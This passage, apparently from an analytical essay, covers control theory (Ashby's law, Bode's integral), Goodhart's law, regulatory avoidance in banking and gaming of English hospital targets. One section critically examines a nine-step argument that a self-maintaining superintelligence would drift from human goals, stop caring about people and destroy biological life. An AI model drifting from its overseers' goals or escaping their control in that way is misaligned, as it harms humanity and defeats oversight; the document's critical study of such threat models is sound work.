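where E is the outcomes, D the disturbances and R the responses. K is buffering, the variety that passive protection removes before the controller has to act. Nine disturbances come to 3.17 bits and three responses to 1.58, which leaves 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. If blinds on the windows reduced the nine levels of heat to three, K would also be 1.58, and three settings would be enough for perfect control. A designer can therefore meet the requirement by shielding the system as well as by making the controller more complex.

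Requisite variety is the strongest general argument for adding controls. If people have nine ways to game a measure and each calls for a different remedy, a body with three remedies will fail against some of them, however wisely it chooses. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. They count speed and reach as part of variety, because a remedy that arrives too late doesn't work. They list requisite variety as one of four things that anyone in control needs, along with the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals fit the larger goal.

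But the law holds only if different disturbances, met by the same response, lead to different outcomes. A circuit breaker makes thousands of different wiring faults safe with a single response, cutting off the current. Similarly, examiners who draw exam topics at random and keep them secret don't need a separate rule for every set of topics a teacher might skip. The law also applies to the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If nobody in the office notices an error of one degree, three settings are as good as nine.

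Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both can be right, since the arithmetic is certain wherever the law's condition holds, but someone has to check whether a given system meets that condition.

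### What a controller has to know

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seem to require even more complexity. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely.

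In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator sees the state of the system and picks a response, perhaps partly at random. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make outcomes more predictable by shifting towards whichever of A and B is already more common, so it wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can do equally well with just one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

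The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A regulator that responds identically in every state still follows a rule linking states to responses, so it could count as a model while containing no information about the system. A regulator is optimal if it keeps the outcome constant, so a cooler that always left the office at 40 degrees would be optimal. Only the simplest optimal regulators have to be models, and Conant and Ashby say that others may do just as well, though they are unnecessarily complex. They also admit that, with so many possible definitions of a model, it might seem that one could prove almost anything by choosing the right one, but they think their case is worth singling out.

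The theorem sets an upper limit on how complex a controller needs to be, and Ashby's law sets the lower limit. The upper limit holds because a regulator with one response per state never needs more responses than the system has states.

Some writers on AI safety have applied the theorem well beyond what it proves. *The Verification Gap* cites it, along with results from logic, to argue that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. But the theorem isn't about checking, which can be far simpler than the work it checks. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that two large numbers multiply to a third, even if a big computer took weeks to find the two factors.

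*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a less intelligent agent can't predict what a more intelligent one will do, because it has a worse model of the world. That is true of individual actions, but the less intelligent agent can still make useful predictions. A weak chess player, for example, can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. The paper also argues that people would have to predict an AI system's goal instead of its actions, and more accurately as the system gets better at optimising. This is right when optimising a slightly wrong goal does harm, which happens if the errors in the goal are heavy-tailed but not if they are independent and normally distributed.

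A better theorem in favour of complexity is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller must cancel a persistent disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, it has to contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal. For example, it needs a mechanism that adds up past errors to cancel a steady push, and a 50-hertz oscillator to cancel a 50-hertz hum. The controller therefore has to match the disturbances it is meant to remove, but not everything else about the system.

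A large choice of responses is of little use to a controller that doesn't know which one to pick. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found the limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000):

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, in bits. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the system, and I is the information that the controller's observations give about the system's state. Each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

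In the office, nine equally likely levels of heat have an entropy of 3.17 bits. Leaving the cooler on one setting removes none of it, because every temperature shifts by the same amount. A sensor that reports only "low", "medium" or "high" provides 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits of entropy must remain. The bold choices in the table reach that minimum. With that sensor, a cooler with nine settings would do no better than one with three.

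A useful check on a repair to a proxy is whether it adds information. A new rule that reacts to the same marks as the old rules adds none, while a second test with independent errors does. Gao and colleagues' reward models improved with new comparisons but not with repeated ones, which fits the bound but did not test it. The bound applies to disorder, not value, and stating a safe objective takes further information.

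### Goodhart's law as a shortage of variety

Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, uses cybernetics to explain Goodhart's law. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he argues that the law is about proxies for complex systems' internal states, which nobody can observe directly, rather than about targets in general. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections also remains a good measure for people trying to eliminate smallpox. Davies thinks targets go wrong because they filter out information, although a manager of anything large has to filter out most of it.

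In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies describes Goodhart's law as one way to fail when controlling a high-variety system through a narrow channel of information. A single mark for each school is such a channel. The remedy comes from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to companies. Beer advised managers to agree with a unit on what it will produce and what resources it may use, then leave the rest to the unit without opening the "black box". On this view, gaming is often the unit's attempt to work around the damage from micromanagement.

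Delegation can greatly reduce the number of responses needed for control. If each of ten schools faces one of nine problems on a given day, together they could be in any of 9¹⁰ situations, and a central office with a separate response for each would need about 3.5 billion responses. If the schools' problems don't interact, ten head teachers with nine responses each need only 90 in total. Ashby's law requires the variety to exist somewhere, but it doesn't have to be in the rulebook, so a need for more complex control doesn't necessarily mean a need for more rules.

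Davies concedes that hardly any manager has a completely trustworthy unit to delegate to. Managers without one need redundant measures that they regularly retire and replace. An odd result should prompt a thorough investigation rather than an automatic reward or penalty. This adds measures but puts less pressure on each one.

Readers objected to the smallpox example. Health officials count only the infections that are detected and reported, so they could lower the count by testing less. One reader also pointed out the obvious problem with letting a central bank compile the inflation figures it has to answer for. These objections seem right. Reported smallpox cases are also a proxy, though the gap between them and actual infections is usually smaller and harder to change than the one for the money supply. A more direct measure helps, and so does having it collected by someone other than the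 people being evaluated.

### The price of feedback

Engineers have known since the 1940s that some costs of feedback remain however sophisticated the controller is. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the basic result in 1945. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. An S of 0.1 means that control cuts the disturbance tenfold, and an S of 2 means that control doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral is

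∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

Reductions at some frequencies have to balance increases at others, on a logarithmic scale. Three conditions apply:

- The system and its controller are linear, so that doubling an input doubles the response.
- They are stable when the feedback loop is disconnected.
- The loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, at least in proportion to 1/ω².

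Suppose an engineer wants to cut disturbances tenfold between 0 and 10 radians per second. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so over that range the integral comes to −23. The machine can't respond usefully above 30 radians per second, so only the range from 10 to 30 is available to pay for this. Spreading 23 over a width of 20 gives an average logarithm of 1.15, which means amplifying disturbances there by about 3.2 times. (This is a geometric average, and some frequencies may do worse.)

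| Cut in disturbances from 0 to 10 rad/s | Average amplification if 10 to 30 rad/s pays | Average amplification if 10 to 110 rad/s pays |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| Tenfold | 3.2 | 1.26 |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 1.6 |

The integral does damage when the range of frequencies is limited. Over a wide enough range, the amplification becomes negligible. Instability makes the damage worse. If errors in the machine would grow as e^(4t) without control, the integral has to equal 4π, or about 12.6, instead of zero. The tenfold cut then causes an average amplification of 5.9 in the narrower range.

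Whether this trade-off helps depends on the frequencies of the disturbances. Suppose 99% of their variance is below 10 radians per second and 1% is between 10 and 30. Cutting the amplitude of the slower disturbances tenfold reduces their variance a hundredfold, while amplifying the faster ones uniformly by a factor of 3.2 increases their variance about tenfold. The total variance falls to about 11% of its original value. If 10% of the variance had been in the upper range, the total would have risen slightly, to about 101%.

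The same sum applies to a small circuit and a large computer, as long as both meet the conditions. Adding components doesn't in itself increase the sum, and a more elaborate controller can shift the amplification to frequencies where it does little harm. Bode's integral is therefore evidence that control involves a trade-off, not that making a controller more complex reverses its effect.

Advance warning of disturbances can improve control. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in an icy wind. If the cow's body reacted only to the temperature of its blood, the blood would have to cool before the body responded, but nerves in the skin detect the cold first. Nuno Martins, Munther Dahleh and John Doyle (2007) extended Bode's integral to controllers that receive information about disturbances before they arrive. The limit then loosens by an amount equal to the rate at which the information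 comes in.

Bode's integral does not apply to institutions, because schools and banks are not linear systems and people change their behaviour when they learn about a rule. Suppressing one abuse may make another grow, but no theorem guarantees that it will, or by how much. Kentucky's untested subjects did lose lesson time, but researchers had to study the schools to find that out.

### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

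Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson studied a related trade-off in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). In one of their models, sparks land more often in some parts of a forest than in others. A planner arranges firebreaks to save as much timber as possible, which produces small plots where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. The forest loses little timber on average, but the sizes of its fires have a heavy tail, and it becomes very vulnerable to a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks land.

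A simplified version shows where the fragility comes from. A forest has a western and an eastern half, and sparks land in the west a hundred times as often as in the east. In a half with r kilometres of firebreak, each spark burns 100/r hectares. With 11 kilometres of firebreak in total, putting 10 in the west and 1 in the east minimises the average area burned.

| Firebreaks, west and east | Hectares burnt per spark, sparks as expected | Hectares burnt per spark, sparks equally common in both halves |
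|---|---|---|
| 5.5 km and 5.5 km | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 10 km and 1 km | 10.9 | 55.0 |
| 20 km and 2 km | 5.4 | 27.5 |

Compared with spreading the firebreaks evenly, fitting them to past sparks cuts the expected loss by 40% if the pattern holds but triples it if the pattern changes. Doubling the length of firebreak halves the loss in either case, so adding protection does no harm in itself. But if the pattern changes, 22 kilometres fitted to the old pattern still allow a greater loss than 11 kilometres spread evenly. A long list of rules against last year's tricks may have the same weakness, particularly if writing them took effort that could have gone into general safeguards.

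In *Complexity and Robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle note that a Boeing 777 has about 150,000 subsystem modules. A much simpler aircraft could fly in ideal conditions, and most of the extra complexity is there to cope with bad weather, worn parts and varying loads. Carlson and Doyle do not conclude that simple designs are safer.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in. Safeguards are also parts, so adding them can create new interactions. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, where a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant in 1966 and some of the fuel melted. Engineers had installed the zirconium late in construction as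 an extra safety measure.

The number of possible interactions between controls grows much faster than the number of controls. With n controls there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 controls make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Suppose that each control prevents harm worth 1 unit and that each pair causes harm worth 0.05 units on average. The 21st control then adds no net benefit, and the 22nd makes matters worse. With 41 controls, the harm from the pairs cancels the entire benefit. More control can therefore make things worse, but this result depends on every new control interacting with all the old ones. If designers keep the controls in separate groups of five, 20 controls make only 40 pairs, and each group adds a net benefit of 4.5 units, however many groups there are.

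Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of complex organisations that seldom fail: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a large power company. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini summarised the findings in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). These organisations gave people overlapping duties, so that several watched for the same mistake, and rewarded staff for reporting their own errors. When work became hectic, decisions moved from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. All this is expensive and complex, but much of the variety is in trained people rather than written procedures.

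Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The air force had sent it to watch the base as a backup in case communications failed. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

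Both sides relied heavily on selected cases. Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group from organisations with good records, so neither could measure how often an added safeguard helps. Measuring that would require comparing similar systems with different numbers of safeguards. Tainter's much larger claim about societies is even harder to test.

### Could anything control a self-sufficient AI?

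The most sweeping claim about the limits of control comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry and two writers who have developed and explained Landry's work, Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo. They consider AI that can maintain itself and keep learning without humans or any other organic life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's argument, claims that keeping such a system aligned with humans from outside is "strictly impossible" in the long term. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps and aims only to show that it is plausible.

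1. No system, not even an ASI, can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects that even the ASI can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts will eventually act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over parts that serve the ASI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
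6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore replace the others over time.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The ASI therefore ends up expanding until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Supporters call this substrate needs convergence, because the machines converge on the needs of the material they are made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

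Step 7 needs the further assumption that machines will spread deadly conditions across the planet, which again depends on control failing. Petillo points out that making silicon wafers takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person, but a factory can keep those conditions indoors. Supporters and critics agree that step 5 is the crux, and it is best read as a conjecture. Petillo leaves out the proof, and when a reader asked for a link to it, the reply was that people had to understand the premises before a formal version would be useful. LessWrong's *Limits to Control*, a page about this field of research, lists discovering impossibility theorems among the field's aims.

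Some of the support comes from logic. Alignment Forum's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* contends that it is undecidable whether the builders of a general AI have fully defined its intentions, meaning no procedure could settle it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses similar results to argue that complete control of AI, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. But a system could fall well short of that standard and still leave the Earth habitable. None of the known theorems establishes step 5 without a further premise.

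| Result | What it proves | What step 5 also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby's law | Too few responses leave several outcomes, if its condition holds | Some of those outcomes are lethal, and no buffer can prevent them |
| Touchette and Lloyd's bound | Each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of disorder | The ASI can't get enough information about dangerous changes |
| Bode's integral | Linear feedback amplifies disturbances at some frequencies | The amplified disturbances lead to runaway growth |
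| Undecidability | No single procedure works for every possible program | The ASI can't limit itself to parts that it is able to check |

Petillo supports step 5 mostly by analogy. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a small error in a forecast grows until the forecast is useless. Petillo's *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* (2024) compares a self-sufficient AI to the psychohistorians of Isaac Asimov's novels, who try to steer a whole civilisation. But a controller that keeps measuring and correcting doesn't need a long forecast. For example, the James Webb Space Telescope circles a point from which the gravity of the Sun and the Earth would gradually pull it away, and brief engine burns every few weeks keep it in place.

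In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a critic similarly argues that small errors don't have to build up. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups that cancel errors out, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. A supporter replies that backups work in aviation because the software isn't constantly changing, while a learning system keeps changing itself. Another supporter cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That example supports both sides, because the tighter controls didn't prevent the accident, but the aircraft landed with everyone alive.

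Supporters also argue that selection makes these errors different from ordinary faults, since the changes that spread are the ones that the checks miss. Suppose that growth-oriented parts multiply by 5% in each round of maintenance, and that checks remove a tenth of them. Their number is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each round, so they die out. Now suppose a new type escapes the checks completely and starts as one part in a million. It can grow a millionfold in about 280 rounds, but if the ASI discovered it at round 200, it would still make up less than 2% of the parts. Step 5 is true only if some such type always appears and always goes unnoticed for long enough. That depends on how good detection can be, which neither the theorems nor the analogies establish.

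Another critic suspects that the argument works only given infinite time, or an incompetent superintelligence that puts too little effort into watching for these changes. Petillo answers that it needs neither, because the task is impossible however well the superintelligence uses its resources, but this reply depends on the missing proof.

Another objection is that an aligned ASI could work this out itself. One commenter compares it to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill his neighbours at the next full moon. Someone who cared about the village would act before then, and an ASI that cared about people could shut itself down. A supporter of the theory responds that the ASI might already have stopped caring about people by the time it understood the danger, or might also want something else, such as to build a better successor. Either would be dangerous even if step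 5 were false.

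## Do systems of targets and rules grow costlier and less effective over time?

Whether anyone could control a self-sufficient AI depends on what happens over a very long time, which nobody can observe. But governments have run systems of targets and rules for decades, and people often complain that these systems cost more and achieve less as they age. Four separate processes could have that effect:

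- People solve the cheapest problems first, so each further improvement costs more.
- Banks, schools and hospitals find ways round the rules, and officials respond with new rules.
- Officials add rules more readily than they remove them.
- Control that prevents small disturbances leaves a system more exposed to large ones.

Progress slows when the easy problems run out, but earlier gains remain. But firefighters who put out every small fire may eventually face a worse one than if they had done nothing.

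### The cheapest problems first

In Joseph Tainter's account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They create specialists, departments, regulations and records, all of which take labour, money or energy to maintain. Tainter (2006) argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* that people first try the solutions that need the fewest resources, so each extra unit of effort eventually achieves less. A society that keeps adding complexity may come to need more resources than its members can provide. An anonymous reviewer of his 1988 book, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, sums up the thesis as collapse in response to declining returns on complexity.

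Tainter cites American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910, when farmers fed their cows better, improved hygiene and began producing milk in the winter. Milk per cow rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. He also cites a Soviet study from 1924, in which each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5%, the third by 8% and the next three by 4–5% each. In both cases, returns diminished but did not turn negative, since the farmers still got more milk and the workers still gained skill.

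Tainter's most striking figure is for American medicine. He divides life expectancy by the share of national output spent on health care, and finds that this index of productivity fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But the index includes the years people would have lived without any health care. Suppose people would live to 50 with no health care, to 60 if the country spent 4% of its output on it, and to 75 if it spent 10%. Each percentage point then adds 2.5 years, so returns are constant, yet the index falls by half, from 15 to 7.5. Tainter may still be right that doctors conquered the cheap diseases first (the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000), but a fall in the index doesn't establish it.

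According to Utah State University, Tainter and his colleagues later examined three million patents and found that research teams had grown much larger since the mid-1970s, while the number of patents per inventor had dropped. This suggests that inventing things is getting harder, although patents vary enormously in value and Tainter calls them a controversial measure.

None of these figures measures complexity. Tainter defines it as differentiation in structure and behaviour, or the degree of organisation or constraint, or both. A government that replaces ten special taxes with one strict universal tax has reduced differentiation and may have increased constraint, so we can't tell from the definition whether its tax system is now more complex. Without a unit of complexity, nobody can calculate the return per unit, so Tainter uses labour, schooling or money instead.

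His historical cases also end differently. After the wars of the third century, Roman emperors doubled the army and enlarged the government. Peasants abandoned their land to escape the taxes that paid for this expansion, and the western empire fell in 476. Byzantine emperors faced a similar crisis in the seventh century, but they cut soldiers' pay, gave them land to farm and merged local government into the army. After 840 their empire nearly doubled in size, though by then its cities had shrunk and education had mostly dwindled to basic reading and arithmetic. The states of early modern Europe expanded their armies and governments as Rome had, and several of their armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700. They avoided collapse because they found new resources overseas and later burned fossil fuels.

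New energy or technology can therefore offset diminishing returns. If a society gets a benefit of A√n from n units of complexity, where A reflects its technology, then going from 25 units to 100 halves the benefit of adding one more, but doubling A restores it. Tainter accepts that returns can be offset this way and attributes much of Europe's success to luck. But this makes his thesis hard to test, because he can count a society's decline as evidence for it and attribute another society's continued growth to a lucky find. He also thinks that complexity has, on balance, made people better off.

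### One round of regulation and avoidance

Returns could diminish in this way even if everyone obeyed every rule. The American economist Edward Kane studied what happens when people look for ways around the rules. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, Kane (2013) describes a "regulatory dialectic" in which regulators impose a burden, firms find a legal way to avoid it, and regulators respond with new rules, which firms then try to avoid. Firms adapt faster than regulators do, and the process never reaches a stable state.

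Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes a full cycle of American limits on bank interest. Many people blamed the bank failures of the Depression on excessive competition for deposits. In 1933 Congress banned interest on current accounts and told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to cap the rates on savings. The caps made little difference for about thirty years. In 1936, for example, banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings, while the government was paying less than 0.25% on its short-term debt.

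By 1966 the government was paying nearly 5% interest. The Federal Reserve had just raised the caps, and large banks used the new limits to draw money away from the savings and loan associations that financed mortgages. Congress responded by capping those associations' rates too, at slightly higher levels. As interest rates kept rising, banks gave depositors toasters and umbrellas and sold them services below cost. Savings banks devised interest-bearing accounts that customers could use almost like chequing accounts. From 1972, money market funds offered savers a market rate outside the banking system. There were 36 such funds in 1975 and 649 by 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025).

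Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* states that a rule keeping firms out of a business works only while getting round the rule costs more than the extra profit from doing so. The same applies to savers. A saver with $10,000 who could get 5% from a bank and 5.5% from a fund would gain $50 a year by moving the money, which might not be worth the trouble. If the fund paid 10%, the gain would be $500. The caps gave way because rising interest rates increased the gain from avoiding them, while better technology reduced the cost.

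The official response took much longer than the banks' inventions. In 1972 a presidential commission recommended lifting the savings caps gradually. Congress didn't vote to do so until 1980, and it kept the ban on paying interest on business current accounts until 2011.

By then money market funds had become the next problem. They aim to repay every share at a fixed $1, so if their investments lose value, the first investors to leave get the full price and the others bear the loss. In September 2008 investors withdrew over $400 billion from funds that held private debt. Regulators later allowed funds to block or charge for withdrawals during a run. When the pandemic began in 2020, investors who feared that a fund would lock them in had a reason to leave early, and Federal Reserve History concludes that this safeguard against runs made them worse. This is a clear case of reversal, but regulators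 largely removed the safeguard in 2023.

An endless cycle of regulation and avoidance doesn't have to get worse with each round. Suppose banks take a year to find a loophole and regulators take three years to close it. A loophole is then open for three years out of every four, and that share stays the same as long as both sides keep their pace. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, argues that in periods of rapid change firms respond sooner and regulators later. If banks took only six months and regulators took five years, a loophole would be open 91% of the time.

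Some avoidance is also good for the public. The money market funds gave small savers a return they could not earn under the caps. After the post-2008 reforms, much of the money moved into funds that hold only government debt. These funds face lighter rules because they are safer, so those investors avoided the stricter rules by taking less risk.

### Why old rules stay

The interest caps lasted so long partly because some people benefited from them. Small banks and savings institutions tended to oppose repeal, as did groups representing estate agents, builders and workers, who wanted to protect mortgage lenders. As late as 2011, one small bank told regulators that the ban on paying interest was one of the main ways it built its business. Kane observed that, apart from the interest caps, federal regulators had abandoned few of their financial rules, though market changes had made many of them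 less effective.

A bias towards adding rules doesn't necessarily make a rulebook grow for ever. If an agency adds 10 rules and drops 2% of its existing ones each year, the rulebook stops growing at 500 rules, because 2% of 500 is 10. If it drops 10% a year, growth stops at 100. A rulebook grows without limit only if the agency removes almost no rules or keeps adding them faster.

Overlapping rules can also be useful. Kane thought competition between regulators brought long-term benefits that critics missed. Agencies facing similar problems will try different solutions, and firms can sometimes leave an agency whose rules no longer make sense. This costs more in the short run but limits the damage if one agency gets things wrong.

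### Preventing every small fire

Successful control can also cause problems later. In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) argue that managers who reduce the natural variation in an ecosystem often do well at first but make it less resilient. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, define resilience as the ability to go through a disturbance, change, and reorganise while keeping the same basic structure and ways of functioning.

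Forest fire suppression is a standard example. In 1935 the US Forest Service set out to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. In dry pine forests, frequent small fires had burned off dead wood and young trees. Without those fires, fuel built up, so any fire that escaped burned hotter and was harder to stop. The Forest Service dropped the policy in the 1970s and began to let some fires burn.

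Suppose fuel builds up by one unit a year, a fire burns all of it, and the damage is the square of the amount of fuel. A fire every ten years does 100 units of damage each time, or 1,000 in a century. If firefighters prevent every fire for 99 years and fail in the hundredth, the damage is 10,000. An official who tracked the area burnt each year would have recorded zero for 99 years and missed the growing risk, because that measure leaves out the fuel.

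But if damage rose only in proportion to fuel, the total would be 1,000 either way. Suppressing small fires does more harm than good only when damage grows faster than fuel, which varies among forests. Some high, cool forests naturally burn once a century or less, so a few decades of firefighting have little effect on their fuel.

Holling and Meffe think further regulation cannot cure this kind of failure, and they recommend keeping the natural variation that makes a system resilient. That remedy may be more complex than the policy it replaces, since crews who burn a forest on purpose need weather forecasts, firebreaks and people standing by. Kane describes a similar problem in banking, where large banks take bigger risks because they expect the government to rescue them. Preventing bank failures therefore changes how banks behave as well as how risk builds up.

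### What American health care spends on measurement

Few institutions have tracked what their measures cost, but some figures exist for American health care. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, at first cut payments by 0.4% to hospitals that didn't report 10 quality measures. *Financial impact of reducing door-to-balloon time in ST-elevation myocardial infarction* reports that the number of measures then rose to 21, with more planned.

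Medicare is only one of many bodies that ask for data. Casalino, Gans and colleagues (2016), in *US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually*, cite a count of 1,367 measures among state and regional agencies. Only 20% of these were used by more than one programme. A study of 23 health insurers found 546 more, few of which matched one another or the 1,700 in federal use. For example, one Medicare programme judged diabetes control by whether a blood test result was above or below 8%, while most insurers used 9%. Kane's argument for overlapping regulators doesn't apply here, because a doctor with patients from several insurers has to satisfy all of them.

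Casalino and colleagues surveyed 394 medical practices in late 2014. The practices spent 15.1 hours per doctor each week dealing with quality measures. Doctors spent 2.6 of those hours themselves, enough time to see about nine more patients, and other staff spent the rest. This work cost $40,069 per doctor per year, or $15.4 billion a year across four common specialties. These figures may be too high, since practices that disliked the measures may have been more willing to respond, and one person in each practice had to estimate everybody's time.

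Hospitals have costs of their own. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) found that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported 162 measures in 2018. This took 108,478 hours of work, equivalent to more than 50 full-time jobs, and cost about $5.6 million including outside suppliers. Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of quality metric reporting* notes that 97 of the measures applied to hospitals nationwide. The cost per measure depended heavily on how the hospital collected the data:

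| Source of the data | Number of measures | Cost per measure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 96 | $37,554 |
| Staff reading patients' charts | 26 | $33,871 |
| Electronic data | 4 | $1,902 |

If the claims-based measures had cost as little as the electronic ones, the hospital would have spent about $2.2 million on the same number of measures instead of $5.6 million. It might not be able to achieve all of that saving, because the four electronic measures could be unusually simple. Still, the number of measures is a poor guide to their burden. The $5.6 million was also only about 0.2% of the hospital's annual spending, which Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* puts at $2.4 billion.

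Evidence that the burden is growing is weaker. In Casalino and colleagues' survey, 81% of practices said they were putting in more effort than three years earlier, but they were relying on memory. The survey's estimates were also much higher than those from a 2006 survey, but the two surveys used different methods.

Neither cost study tested whether patients did better. Only 27% of practices thought the measures represented the quality of their care even moderately well, and 28% used their scores to decide what to improve. Doctors may underrate measures that annoy them, so death rates are better evidence. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Ashish Jha and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 hospitals that could earn bonuses for good scores with more than 3,000 that couldn't. Over six years, deaths within 30 days of admission fell by about the same amount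 in both groups, so the study found little benefit from the bonuses. It could not test the benefit of measuring, because both groups published their scores.

The American College of Surgeons proposed over 130 standards for operations but chose only six to put into practice. *American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes* argues that anyone adding to hospitals' reporting requirements should first have strong evidence that the additions help patients.

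### English waiting times

Researchers have better evidence on the effect of targets in England, because Scotland provides a comparison. In 2001 the government began rating English health organisations each year, with up to three stars. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, with extra weight on a few, such as waiting times. Managers who missed them could lose their jobs. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

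In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. The official results were impressive. The share of patients who stayed in accident and emergency departments for more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Officially, almost nobody on an English waiting list in March 2003 had waited more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

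Bevan and Hood also found plenty of gaming:

- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times to fall below the limit.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
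- Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records.
- A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In 2004/05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen within that time. That was up from 69% two years earlier, so patients reported an improvement too. Nobody audited the official figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the real improvement was unknown.

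The effect of England's waiting-time targets can be estimated by comparison with Scotland, which shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the targets regime. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared how waiting lists changed in each country, which removes the effect of anything that changed both equally. Relative to Scotland, the number of English patients waiting over six months fell by about 20%, and the number waiting over a year by about 60%. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but English lists improved more in both.

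In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) then looked at how long patients had waited before treatment. The targets had cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals carried out more planned treatment and no less emergency care, and there was no sign that they had treated patients out of order to meet the targets. Some hospitals had suspended patients or removed them from their waiting lists, but this did not appear to harm patients' health.

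These results are consistent with Bevan and Hood, because a hospital can falsify some of its figures and still treat people sooner. OHE (2016) notes that the finding of no damage to care relies on death and readmission rates, which would not reveal patients who went blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment. The targets did good on average, but they also did serious harm that these rates could not detect.

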